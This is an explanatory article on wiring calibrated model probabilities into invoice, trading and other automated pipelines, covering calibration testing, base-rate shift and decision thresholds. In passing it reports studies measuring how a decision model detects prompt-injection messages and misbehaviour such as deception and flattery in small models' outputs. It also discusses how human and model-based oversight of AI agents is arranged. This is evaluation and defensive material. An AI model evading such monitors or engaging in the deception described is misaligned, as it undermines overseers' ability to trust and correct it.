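# Automated decision pipelines: wiring model probabilities into trading and enterprise systems, and what happens when human checks are removed

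## What the pipelines are and where their probabilities come from

A decision pipeline is a chain of software that takes in data, gets a model's output, applies a rule to it and carries out an action. Banks have used such pipelines for decades, for example to score card payments for fraud and decline those that score too high. Trading firms use them to buy and sell securities, and other companies use them to post invoices, reorder stock or route complaints. The model's output is usually a probability, or a score that the software treats as one, and the software acts when the number passes a threshold. Until recently, a firm that wanted such a number for a new task usually had to train its own model. Since September 2026, several AI companies have sold general-purpose models that return a probability for almost any question with a fixed set of answers. These models make pipelines much easier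 to build, including pipelines with no people in them.

### An invoice and a trade

Suppose a manufacturer receives an emailed invoice for 200 steel brackets, totaling €4,180. Software reads the supplier's name, the amount and the order number from the attachment. It fetches the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record from the firm's enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which records and runs its accounts, purchasing, stock and production. A model receives the three documents and returns a probability of 0.97 that the invoice matches the order and the delivery. The firm's rule is to post any invoice with a probability above 0.95 and an amount under €10,000, and to send the rest to a clerk. This invoice meets both conditions, so the ERP software enters a debt to the supplier and schedules the payment. The pipeline stores the documents, the probability, the rule and the number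 of the accounting entry.

An accounts clerk used to compare those three documents and type the entry, and a manager approved larger sums. The clerk also noticed things that no procedure mentioned, such as a change in the supplier's bank account since last month. The pipeline checks for such a change only if someone has built that check into it.

A trade goes through the same stages. An investment fund's model takes in prices and company news and forecasts one share's return over the next day. It gives a 54% chance of a rise, and the fund's rule is to buy above 53%. A trading engine, the software that turns trading decisions into orders, splits the purchase into smaller orders, chooses prices and exchanges, sends the orders and counts the shares bought. The fund then records the new position in its books. A portfolio manager used to read the forecast and decide whether to believe it, and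 a trader used to place the order and could hold back if the quantity looked strange.

The two probabilities differ in how easily the firm can check the result and undo the action. Someone can usually find out whether an invoice matches, and the firm can reverse a wrong entry before the money leaves. But if a share falls after a forecast gave it a 54% chance of rising, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because it left a 46% chance that the share would not rise. Distinguishing a true 54% from a coin toss takes roughly a thousand independent trades. The fund also can't reverse a purchase, and can only sell the shares at whatever price the market then offers.

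### Four sources of the number

The oldest source of these probabilities is a classifier that the firm trains on its own records. With 50,000 past invoices, each marked to show whether a clerk later corrected it, the firm can fit a formula that weighs features such as the price difference from the order and the supplier's history. Logistic regression, the simplest common version, adds the weighted features into one number z and converts it to a probability as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that z = 0 gives 50% and z = 3 gives about 95%. The main advantage is that the probability is based on the firm's own invoices. But the firm needs marked records to train the classifier, and it has to train a new one for each new question.

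A statistical forecast gives an expected value and a spread, which together determine the probability. The fund's model expects a return of 0.1% with a standard deviation of 1%. Zero is a tenth of a standard deviation below the expected return, and in a normal, bell-shaped distribution 54% of outcomes are above that point. A stock planner does the same calculation. If the forecast for next week's demand is 500 units with a standard deviation of 80, and the warehouse holds 600, the chance of running out is about 11%. Both calculations assume a normal distribution. Real returns, and often real demand, take extreme values more often than this distribution predicts, so a forecast can be about right about the 54% and badly wrong about events expected one day in a thousand.

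Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, offered a shortcut. A developer can paste in the invoice and ask for a reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with a field for the model's confidence. The reply might give 0.92, but the model generates those digits in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing ties them to how often it is right. Citing earlier research, Roitman (2026), an AI researcher writing independently, calls such stated confidence "notoriously poorly calibrated" in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*. Almeida (2026), who founded the startup TypeSafe AI and has an alternative to sell, describes it as overconfident and inconsistent in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*.

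Some developers use the model's token probabilities instead. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the model answers "Yes" and that token had a probability of 0.98, this is the probability that "Yes" comes next, not the probability that the invoice matches. The model may split the probability of one answer among several wordings ("Yes", "Correct", "It matches"), so that no single token has the answer's full probability. And if the model reasons in writing first, the final "Yes" follows from that reasoning and can have a probability near 1 even if the reasoning contains a mistake.

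Training can widen the gap between a token's probability and the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a model's evidence supports "yes" at 70%, and training gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. If the model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, it scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average. If it always answers "yes", it scores 0.70. Training therefore pushes the probability of the "yes" token towards 100%, while the chance that "yes" is right stays at 70%. Some models do not provide token probabilities at all. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support log probabilities, the form in which developers normally receive them.

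The fourth source is a decision model, which answers questions that have a fixed set of answers by returning a probability for each answer, without writing text. Its makers train it for the probability itself. One way is to penalize the model by the squared gap between the stated probability q and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. In the 70% case, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest at q = 0.7. The average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Statisticians call penalties of this kind proper scoring rules. Roitman lists them among the training techniques for good probabilities, together with TypeSafe's own method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions.

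### How a decision model works

A developer sends Jev, TypeSafe's model, a document or record to judge (TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* calls this a state) and a list of questions, each of which is one of three types. For a yes/no question, the developer supplies a statement and Jev returns one number between 0 and 1. (TypeSafe calls this type Noul, short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution of a single yes-or-no event.) For a choice question, the developer lists options and Jev returns the chosen option, a probability for every option and a separate confidence figure. For a score question, the developer describes each level of an ordered scale and Jev returns a position on that scale, with probabilities and a confidence figure.

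Jev evaluates all the questions separately and in parallel, against the same state. Because it doesn't generate text, the answers come back together and extra questions add little time. Google's competing model, Gemini Decision 1, also "scores options without token-by-token decoding", according to two of its developers quoted in *Google enters decision model market with Gemini Decisions API* (Deutscher, 2026).

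TypeSafe AI advises developers to limit each question to one narrow point that a knowledgeable person could judge in a few seconds, and to combine the answers in code. For the invoice, that might mean separate questions about the supplier, the quantity and the price. If each answer is 97% likely to be right, the chance that all three are right is between 91% and 97%, depending on how often the errors fall on the same invoices. It is closer to 97% if the errors tend to share a cause, such as a bad scan, and closer to 91% if they are unrelated. The firm's threshold of 0.95 falls within that range, so the three probabilities alone are not enough to determine whether the invoice meets it.

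The outputs are also easy to misread. A yes/no result of 0.03 is a confident no, and 0.5 indicates uncertainty. In a choice question, the probabilities cover only the options the developer listed. If those are "matches" and "wrong price", and the invoice duplicates one the firm has already paid, all of the probability is still split between those two options.

Jev cannot return an answer outside the permitted set or in the wrong format, so the receiving software has nothing to parse or repair. Almeida's claim that Jev "can't" hallucinate is true only in this narrow sense, because Jev can still assign a probability of 0.99 to a wrong answer. It also gives no reasons. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, calls this a step further towards black-box machine learning, since an LLM will at least offer a justification, even if nobody can be sure that it is accurate.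 When he asked Jev "Good city?" about each city in the San Francisco Bay Area, Cupertino came top and East Palo Alto bottom, with no explanation. He hopes nobody uses Jev to rank job applicants. In the invoice pipeline, a clerk who receives a doubtful invoice marked 0.62 gets no hint of where to look unless the developer has split the question into smaller ones.

### The products, their prices and their uses

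TypeSafe opened early access to Jev on 14 September 2026. Deutscher reports that Jev gained a million users within a few days, and that three weeks after the launch TypeSafe raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. OpenAI announced a rival, the Decisions API (an API lets one program call another), at its developer conference on 29 September. OpenAI dates the beta to 6 October and the general release to 22 October. The service runs on GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, found its interface very similar to Jev's in concept, with the same three question types. Google followed with the Gemini Decisions API on 11 November.

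OpenAI's price and customer reports appear in *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a news summary of the company's launch post. The response time of about 150 milliseconds comes from the conference announcement, which 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews in *OpenAI 推出 Decisions API，与 Jev 正面竞争*.

| Service | Price per million input tokens | Response time, from the maker | Input | Source |
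|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.042 | 70–500 ms | Text, structured data | Almeida; Willison |
| OpenAI Decisions API | $0.10 ($0.01 for cached input) | about 150 ms | Text, images, structured data | *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*; 杨 |
| Gemini Decisions API | $0.10 | 150–250 ms | Text, audio, images, video | Deutscher |

None of the three charges for output. If an invoice with its order and delivery record comes to 2,000 tokens, asking a question about each of 10,000 invoices costs roughly 84 cents with Jev and $2 with either competitor. A clerk earns either amount in minutes. At those prices, almost all of the running cost of a checked pipeline goes to paying the people who do the checking, so anyone trying to save money will look at cutting those checks next.

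The speed claims depend heavily on the comparison. Almeida puts Jev at 40 to 200 times the speed of frontier LLMs, measured mostly from laptops on the US West Coast, where the service runs. He also concedes that TypeSafe cannot prove its price is not subsidized. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) claims a speedup of up to ten times over the same Luna model used through the company's ordinary interface. Customers mostly report smaller gains. In a test on 30 insurance certificates, the document-storage company Box found route selection about five times faster with the same accuracy. Thirty cases can be enough to measure speed but are too few to measure accuracy well, since even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

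Almeida proposes "smart if-statements" in ordinary software where a hand-written rule would be too brittle, and also suggests using Jev to check the output of other models. OpenAI suggests uses in the many small choices a program makes, such as identifying the type of a document, deciding which team should get a request, or choosing what the software should do next. 杨 proposes a more cautious arrangement, in which the model suggests an answer when a firm's existing rules don't settle a case, and the rule software makes the final decision. Among the customers in OpenAI's launch material, the financial software company Ramp comes closest to accounting work. It uses the API to attribute its AI costs to the tasks that caused them.

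### Being right 95% of the time

The central argument for decision models, which Almeida makes, is that a model that does a task correctly 95% of the time cannot automate it if it gives no sign of when it is wrong. If such a model processes 10,000 invoices, 500 come out wrong. Nothing distinguishes them from the other 9,500, so a firm that wants to catch them has to check all 10,000 and has saved nothing. If the model instead returns an accurate 99% probability of being correct for each of 8,000 invoices, those 8,000 contain about 80 errors and the remaining 2,000 contain about 420. Clerks can then find more than four-fifths of the mistakes by checking a fifth of the invoices.

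All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 99% probability happen about 99% of the time. Similarly, if a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 80% of the days to which she gave an 80% chance of rain. One day's weather can't show whether she is well calibrated. TypeSafe and Google both advertise their models as calibrated, and a firm can test that claim on its own cases.

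Calibration alone is not enough, because the probabilities also have to differ between the good cases and the bad ones. A forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days could announce 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast would not help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A model that gave every invoice a 95% chance of being correct would also be calibrated if 95% of them were correct, but it would not help the clerks decide which ones to check.

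Almeida's sentence is also too strong because firms do automate tasks with unmarked errors when the errors do little harm. Spam filters, for example, sometimes misfile wanted email. Sometimes a simple check finds the errors without help from the model, such as when the lines of an invoice do not add up to its total. The argument holds best where a mistake would do serious harm and no check outside the model would reveal it.

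### Where the person stands

The same pipeline can run with a person who approves each action (which engineers call human in the loop), a person who watches and can intervene (on the loop), or nobody (out of the loop). In practice, these differ in what happens if nobody acts. If a clerk has to approve an invoice, the invoice waits until she does. If she only watches, the software posts it unless she steps in. If nobody is watching, the software posts it, and the supplier may be the first to notice a mistake.

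Human monitoring is much more useful in pipelines where there is a delay between a decision and its effect. A decision model answers in a fraction of a second, faster than anyone can read the question, so a person monitoring the pipeline cannot realistically stop a single decision, but she can notice a pattern and halt the stream. She has a month to do so if the ERP software has scheduled a payment for thirty days' time, while a trade may be complete before her screen refreshes.

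A firm can also combine these arrangements in one pipeline. Box, for example, automates routine documents and sends lower-confidence cases to reviewers. Such a system has a human in the loop only for the cases it refers, and the share of cases referred depends on where the firm sets its thresholds.

An approval step no longer necessarily involves a person, and "approved" in a system's log may mean only that a second model returned a low enough risk score. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI added automatic review to its service for running AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps. A model can now approve or deny an agent's requests to use certain tools, based on intent and risk. The monitoring company Datadog has an agent that repairs computer systems on its own, and uses the Decisions API to score the risk of the agent's commands before they run.

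## Testing whether the probabilities can be trusted

A firm can check a vendor's claim of calibration with some of its own cases and a spreadsheet. The manufacturer with the 0.95 rule would draw, say, 1,000 recent invoices at random and send them to the model with exactly the question and documents that the live pipeline will use. A clerk would then decide whether each invoice matched its order and delivery, without seeing the model's answer first, because people tend to agree with a number already on the screen. The sample also has to include invoices that nobody has queried. If the firm tests only queried invoices, it will find far more mismatches than the pipeline will meet in practice.

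### Calculating the calibration error

The firm next sorts the invoices into groups by stated probability, and compares each group's average with the share that turned out to match. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Stated probability of a match | Invoices | Average stated | Share that matched | Gap | Gap × share of all invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 600 | 0.98 | 0.94 (564) | 0.04 | 0.024 |
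| 0.80–0.95 | 200 | 0.88 | 0.80 (160) | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| 0.50–0.80 | 120 | 0.66 | 0.55 (66) | 0.11 | 0.013 |
| Below 0.50 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.30 (24) | 0.10 | 0.008 |

A reliability diagram plots each group's average stated probability on the horizontal axis and its observed share on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the upper three groups fall below the diagonal and the lowest group lies above it, so the model is overconfident, meaning its probabilities are too extreme at both ends.

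The expected calibration error (ECE) is the sum of the last column:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed share in group b − average stated probability in group b|

where n_b is the number of cases in group b and N is the total. In this example it comes to 0.061, or about 6 percentage points. For questions with several options, researchers usually group the answers by the probability of the chosen option and compare it with how often that option was right.

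The firm posts only the 600 invoices in the top row, where it expected 12 wrong postings and would get 36. The ECE of 0.061 doesn't show this excess, or whether the model is too confident or too cautious, because the formula averages the gaps and drops their signs. For a pipeline that acts above a threshold, the gap above that threshold matters more than the average gap.

The choice of groups also affects the result. Suppose one group contains 100 invoices given a 0.82 probability of matching, of which 96 match, and 100 given 0.98, of which 84 match. The group's average probability is 0.90 and 90% of its invoices match, so its gap is zero, even though the probabilities in each half are off by 14 percentage points. Narrower groups would expose the error, but each would contain fewer cases. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) cites earlier work in which a different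 choice of groups changed the ranking of repair methods.

Small samples raise the ECE even if the model is perfectly calibrated. In a group of 20 invoices with a true rate of 90%, the observed share will miss 90% by about 5 points on average, and in a group of 2,000 by about half a point. These chance misses don't cancel out, because the ECE ignores whether each one is too high or too low. The firm can estimate their effect by simulation. It treats each stated probability as true, uses it to draw a random outcome for that case, and computes the ECE across all cases, then repeats this 1,000 times. If the real ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

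### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

If someone halved every probability in the table, the invoices would stay in the same order, but every number would be wrong. Some uses need only the order. *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (2021), from the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, gives the example of online ads. A site can rank ads by predicted clicks without calibration, but it needs calibrated probabilities to calculate how many clicks to expect or whether an ad will earn more than it costs. A clerk who works through the 50 most doubtful invoices each morning also needs only a good ranking, while a rule that posts every invoice above 0.95 needs the probabilities themselves to be right.

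The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of good ranking with poor decisions. On 116 messages, some of which contained instructions meant to hijack an AI model, Jev had an AUROC of 0.982. It generally ranked the attacks above the harmless messages, but it gave half of the attacks probabilities below 0.5. With the threshold at 0.5, it therefore missed those attacks, though it raised no false alarms.

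A lower threshold can fix that, but it would not have helped on another of their datasets, where Jev judged whether clauses in German consumer contracts were void. The AUROC there was only 0.784, and tuning the threshold on separate data did not improve the results. If valid and void clauses are mixed together in the ranking, no adjustment that preserves the order can separate them.

### Can a vendor calibrate a model for everyone?

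Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that TypeSafe cannot deliver calibrated probabilities to all its customers, however well it trains the model. Among emails that Jev rates 70% likely to be spam, the share that are spam depends on which emails a company receives. Two companies can define spam identically and still receive different mixes of email, but Jev returns the same probability to both for the same email and question. If 70% of the emails with this rating are spam at one company and 40% are at another, the rating is too high for the second. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which compares models on seven replications of political science studies, also makes the point that any calibration TypeSafe achieves through training is achieved on its own data.

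The argument is sound, but it matters less the more clearly the input settles the answer. If an invoice, an order and a delivery record all show 200 brackets at the same price, they match regardless of what other invoices the firm receives. But an email announcing a supplier's new bank account might be genuine 99 times in 100 at one firm and 60 times in 100 at a firm that fraudsters are targeting, and the email may contain nothing to distinguish the two situations. So the problem is worst for ambiguous cases, which are also where a firm most needs a good probability.

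Molas's title claims more than his argument supports. He shows that one set of probabilities can't suit every customer, but it may still suit a particular one. The same objection applies to a classifier that a firm trained on its own records, once the traffic changes. He also gives an anecdote in which a user asked Jev about a fair coin and got a 0.92 probability of heads. Differences between customers can't explain that result, because the prompt itself determined the answer. He advises treating Jev's outputs as scores that rank cases well, and measuring calibration on one's own data before relying on the numbers.

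### What independent tests of Jev found

Deußer and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets, covering tasks such as sorting news, routing customer requests and detecting toxic messages. They wrote one question template per dataset, fixed it before the test and gave no examples. The run cost under $10.

Calibration differed by type of question. When Jev chose one option from a list, the ECE was 0.028 over 279,925 answers, and the median ECE over the 22 datasets was the same. The errors were mostly overconfidence, and they were largest where accuracy was low. On a dataset of emotions in short texts, Jev was right 58.5% of the time and the ECE was 0.279. On single yes/no questions, the ECE was 0.052, and Jev's probabilities of "yes" were slightly too low, averaging 46.5% when the true rate was 51.8%.

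The worst results came from asking many yes/no questions about the same text, such as whether it expresses each of 28 emotions. Jev's stated probabilities averaged 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the labels applied, and the ECE was 0.168. Jev answers each question in isolation, so its probabilities don't account for the fact that a text usually expresses only one or two emotions. An invoice pipeline that asks about twenty rare faults separately has the same structure. If Jev behaves the same way there, it will report far too many faults, and clerks will spend time checking invoices with nothing wrong.

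Deußer and colleagues also gave the same requests to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. They assigned each option a one-token code, made the model answer with one of the codes, switched off its written reasoning and read the codes' probabilities. Its ECE averaged 0.075 over 33 datasets, and Jev's averaged 0.074. Token probabilities can therefore be about as well calibrated as a decision model's when a developer obtains them this way.

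Jev may also have seen some of these public tests in training. TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, but on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, Jev did better on the subjects that need calculation than on the others, while both open-weight models did worse on those subjects. Deußer and colleagues think exposure to the questions is the most plausible explanation, though they can't confirm it. Testing Jev on a firm's unpublished invoices would be fairer.

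Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used harder material in *Just Ask Jev*. They asked Jev whether the outputs of five small language models showed any of ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, flattery of the user or leaks of private data. The 7,193 cases came from 44 benchmarks, each with its own rule or AI judge for determining the correct label. On 31 of the benchmarks, they could ask a standard yes/no question and measure Jev's calibration.

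With all the cases pooled, the ECE was 0.047 and the reliability diagram looked good. Within single benchmarks, the median ECE was 0.168, whereas a perfectly calibrated model would have averaged 0.074 on samples of that size. The ECE was above the 95th percentile of the simulated range on 24 of the 31 benchmarks, and chance alone would account for only one or two. Jev's average probability missed the true rate of misbehavior by a median of 12.5 points. It was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, so the errors canceled out when the cases were pooled. Jev ranked cases well on most benchmarks, with a median AUROC of 0.886.

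Faulty labels could have caused some of this, since AI judges supplied many of them. Guo and colleagues therefore looked separately at eight benchmarks whose labels came from known answers or from scorers that earlier researchers had checked against people. The median ECE fell to 0.114, but six of the eight were still outside the chance range. Faulty labels therefore don't explain all of the miscalibration, though the headline figure of 0.168 probably overstates it for clean data.

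The two studies are compatible because they cover different questions and material. Other work has reached similar conclusions. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) compared decision models with human judges on how relevant documents are to a search, and found that none of the models, including Jev, had calibrated raw probabilities. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed 28 papers written within about nine days of Jev's release and concluded that calibration depends on the workload. A firm can't infer from any of these averages how well calibrated a model will be on its own invoices.

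A model that is too confident about foreign suppliers and too cautious about domestic ones could pass a test on all invoices together, because the two errors can cancel out in the average. The firm therefore also needs to repeat the test for each group it would treat as a separate job, with enough cases in each.

### When the base rate changes

A model's probabilities can become badly wrong when the base rate, or how common the outcome is, changes. Suppose a fraud model is calibrated on a test set of 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 honest payments. It gives a score of 0.90 to 90 fraudulent payments and 10 honest ones, so the score matches the actual fraud rate of 90%. In live traffic only 5% of payments are fraudulent, so 2,000 payments include 100 fraudulent and 1,900 honest ones. If the payments of each kind look the same as before, 9 fraudulent and 19 honest payments will score 0.90. The true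 probability of fraud at that score is then 9/28, or about 32%.

The general correction is easiest in odds, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

corrected odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A probability of 0.90 is equivalent to odds of 9. The base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/19, so the corrected odds are 9/19, which again gives a probability of 32%. The same formula corrects 0.99 to 84%. For the corrected probability to be 95%, the model would have to output 0.997.

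That creates a practical problem with Jev, whose interface returned probabilities to only two decimal places when Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem tested it for *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026). A reported 1.00 could be anything from 0.995 to 1. After correction for this change in base rate, that range becomes 91% to 100%, so a firm with a 95% threshold could not tell which payments scored 1.00 qualified.

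The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed. If fraudsters have also found a new method, the fraudulent payments no longer look like the old ones, and the ratio of 9 to 1 no longer holds.

Less extreme changes usually do less damage. Iqbal and colleagues resampled five public datasets to change how common each class was, without altering the texts. Under moderate changes, the average calibration error of most models rose by less than 1.5 points. On some tasks, the error they already had was much larger, such as 0.279 for Jev on detecting hate speech. But an average over many simulated changes can hide a bad one. In the worst case on hate speech, Jev's error rate among the answers confident enough to accept rose by 22 points.

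### Repairing the probabilities

If a model ranks cases well, a firm can often correct its probabilities with a simple formula fitted to labeled cases. The formula adjusts the logarithm of the odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

Temperature scaling divides z by one number, T. A value above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.50, and a value below 1 pushes them away from it. In the invoice table, a T of 1.4 would change 0.98 to 0.94, 0.88 to 0.81 and 0.20 to 0.27, all close to the observed shares. Temperature scaling leaves 0.50 unchanged and never moves a probability across it, so it can't repair a model that reports every fault five times too often.

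Platt scaling replaces z with a × z + b and converts the result back to a probability, as logistic regression does. Multiplying by a stretches or compresses the probabilities, like a temperature, and adding b moves all of them towards "yes" or "no". The base-rate correction is the special case in which a is 1 and b is the logarithm of the new base-rate odds divided by the old. For the fall in the base rate from 50% to 5%, b is −2.94.

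The base-rate correction needs no labels if the firm already knows both base rates. Otherwise the firm has to label a random sample to estimate the rate it doesn't know. If 20 of 400 sampled cases are positive, the rate is 5%, give or take 2 points. Molas says a few hundred labeled examples can be enough for Platt scaling, but the limit is the number of examples of the rarer outcome. Those 400 cases would include only 20 cases of fraud to show how the model scores it. In *Beyond Ranking*, a two-parameter calibration fitted on one year's test collection corrected much of the error and also worked on another year's, which is some evidence that such corrections last.

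Ten labels can be enough for the more modest purpose of choosing a threshold without changing the probabilities. Guo and colleagues did this with ten labeled cases per benchmark, and the median F1 rose from 0.706 to 0.793. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of misbehavior caught with the share of alarms that were right. Most of the gain came from a few benchmarks where Jev ranked cases well but gave low probabilities. On the eight benchmarks with the most reliable labels, the new thresholds made the result slightly worse. Choosing a threshold this way also gives no estimate of how many accepted cases will be wrong.

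The firm must fit the correction on one part of its labeled cases and test it on another. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, warns against fitting the correction on the classifier's own training data, because the classifier does better there than it will on new cases and the corrected probabilities come out too extreme. Even a correction that works on one set of cases can fail on the next. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* cites a Turkish model for which temperature scaling reduced the error on the development data but raised it from 0.027 to 0.045 on held-out customer-support questions. For Laya, the decision model it studies, the paper fits separate corrections by question type and number of options, which makes sense given how differently Jev's question types behave.

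None of these formulas can correct a probability of exactly zero, because zero odds stay zero whatever they are multiplied by. Iqbal and colleagues found that Jev gave the right option a probability of zero in 0.4% to 7% of test cases, depending on the dataset.

With a few hundred labels, a firm can also consider replacing the model. Iqbal and colleagues trained a smaller language model that overtook Jev on hate speech with 100 to 250 labeled posts. On a task with 150 kinds of customer request, the smaller model was not clearly ahead even with 14,939 labeled examples.

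### Correcting without labels

Labels cost money, so researchers have tried to correct for a changed base rate without them. The standard method is expectation-maximization (EM). It starts from the base rate for which the model's probabilities are supposed to be right, and takes the model's average probability on the new cases as a first estimate of the new rate. It then corrects every probability with the odds formula, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better estimate, and repeats these two steps until the estimate settles.

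Iqbal and colleagues found that EM reduced Jev's calibration error under shifted base rates by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, EM lowered the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.571 or 0.690, depending on the starting rate. The two teams measured different things, but the most likely reason for the opposite results is that they started from different points.

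Iqbal and colleagues started from Jev's own average prediction on earlier cases of the same task. If Jev consistently overestimates hate speech, both the old and new averages include that error, so the difference between them mostly reflects a real change in the traffic. Guo and colleagues had no earlier cases for each benchmark, so they started from either 50% or Jev's average over all benchmarks. In both cases, EM treated Jev's consistent error on a benchmark as a change in the base rate.

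Suppose that 40% of the cases in a benchmark are positive, but Jev's average probability is only 28%. EM starts from a positive rate of 50%, so the 28% average lowers its estimate of that rate, and it reduces every probability to match. A case at 0.40 drops to 0.21 in the first round, and the next round starts from an even lower average. Jev's probabilities were already too low on average, and the adjustment makes it miss even more positives.

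Iqbal and colleagues confirmed part of this explanation. On financial news, EM reduced the error from 0.107 to 0.089 when it started from Jev's own average, but raised it to 0.172 when it started from the true share of each class. A firm can't tell from unlabeled cases alone whether the model is biased or the share of each class has changed, so EM is useful only if the firm has kept the model's earlier predictions on the same task.

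Even then, labels help much more than EM alone. On hate speech, EM reduced the error under shift from 0.271 to 0.254. Fitting a temperature and a separate adjustment for each class on about 1,900 labeled posts, then applying EM, reduced it to 0.071. Firms also need to notice when the base rate changes after launch. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *SHIFT-JEV* that counting how often a model gives each answer reveals most of the changes that its confidence misses.

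### Signs of a failed test

Two warning signs can appear before anyone has labeled a case. The first is that the same invoice gets different probabilities on different days. Iqbal and colleagues ran the same cases four times and found that Jev almost always chose the same answer, but that its probabilities sometimes differed by as much as 0.29. If many invoices cross the 0.95 line when the firm sends them again, whether it posts them depends on chance. The second sign is that the probabilities of "the invoice matches" and "the invoice does not match" don't add up to 1. A preprint cited in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* found that Jev's totals missed 1 by 0.064 on average, which is more than the gap between 0.95 and certainty.

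Once the firm has the labels, it should compare the number of wrong actions above its threshold with the number it had allowed for. The pipeline in the invented table fails this test, with three times as many wrong postings as the probabilities implied. A large gap between the average stated probability and the true rate is also a failure, but the firm can usually correct it. If the corrected probabilities are no better on the held-back test cases, the firm needs more labels or a different model.

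The most serious failure is a model that is confidently wrong. On hate speech, Jev gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.9 for 45.5% of posts, but only 67.4% of those answers were right. Recalibration would lower the stated confidence but leave the firm with few answers it could safely act on. Guo and colleagues found an even worse result on social bias, where the tenth of answers in which Jev was most confident were all wrong because the question didn't match what the labels measured. A firm that sees this pattern has to check the question and the labels, then rerun the whole test.

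## Setting the thresholds for acting, referring and refusing

A firm can calculate its threshold from two costs. Let L be the loss from a wrong action, R the cost of having a person review the case, and p the probability that the action is right. If the software acts alone, the firm loses (1 − p) × L on average. If the software refers the case to a reviewer who is always right, the firm pays R. Acting alone is cheaper when (1 − p) × L is less than R, which is the same as

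p > 1 − R/L

Suppose posting a wrong invoice costs $400 on average, including money the firm never recovers and staff time spent recovering the rest, and a clerk's review costs $6. R/L is then 0.015, so the software should post an invoice on its own only if the probability of a match is above 0.985. At these costs, the manufacturer's threshold of 0.95 would be too low. Posting an invoice with a match probability of 0.96 has an expected loss of $16 and saves only a $6 review.

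Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, trace this comparison to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should decline to answer. The result depends heavily on the probability being right. Suppose a wrong posting costs $400, a review costs $6, and 100,000 invoices score 0.985 but only 95% of them match. The firm expects 1,500 wrong postings, or $6 per invoice, and gets 5,000, or $20 per invoice. The extra $14 per invoice adds up to $1.4 million, which the firm would have avoided by sending them all to a clerk. The probability was off by only 3.5 points, but each point costs $4 per invoice, so the firm should recalibrate before it sets the threshold.

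### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers also let some errors through. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, adds this to the formula. If a share r of cases is still wrong after review, a referral costs R + r × L, and acting alone is cheaper when

p > 1 − r − R/L

The threshold falls from 0.985 to 0.975 if clerks leave 1% of the invoices wrong, and to 0.935 if they leave 5% wrong. Worse reviews therefore justify more automation, even though automation is no safer. An invoice right at the 0.935 threshold costs the firm an expected $26 whether or not a clerk checks it. The firm would probably do better to improve the reviews.

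The formula assumes that reviewers are equally reliable on every case, but they receive the cases that were difficult for the model. The relevant comparison is between the reviewer's accuracy and the model's on those cases. Yu and colleagues tested this with a model that was right on 92.7% of all cases and about 93% of the referred ones. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, and those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. A firm can estimate r by having a second person recheck a sample of reviewed cases.

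### Refusing a case

The software can also refuse an invoice and return it to the supplier. Suppose refusing a matching invoice costs $40, counting a late-payment charge and some annoyance. If p is the probability that the invoice matches, refusing it costs p × $40 on average, which is less than a $6 review when p is below 0.15. The pipeline then posts invoices with p above 0.985, refuses those with p below 0.15 and refers the rest for review.

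Yu and colleagues give the example of salmon in the Columbia River, which suffer when the water is warmer than 18°C. Their model predicts from weather and river flow whether the water will be that warm on a given day. They assume that missing a warm day costs 100 times as much as an expert's review, and that a false alarm costs three times as much as a review. The software therefore needs a different confidence threshold for each decision. It may treat a day as safe only if the chance of warm water is below 1%, but it may raise the alarm even if the chance of being wrong is as high as 33%.

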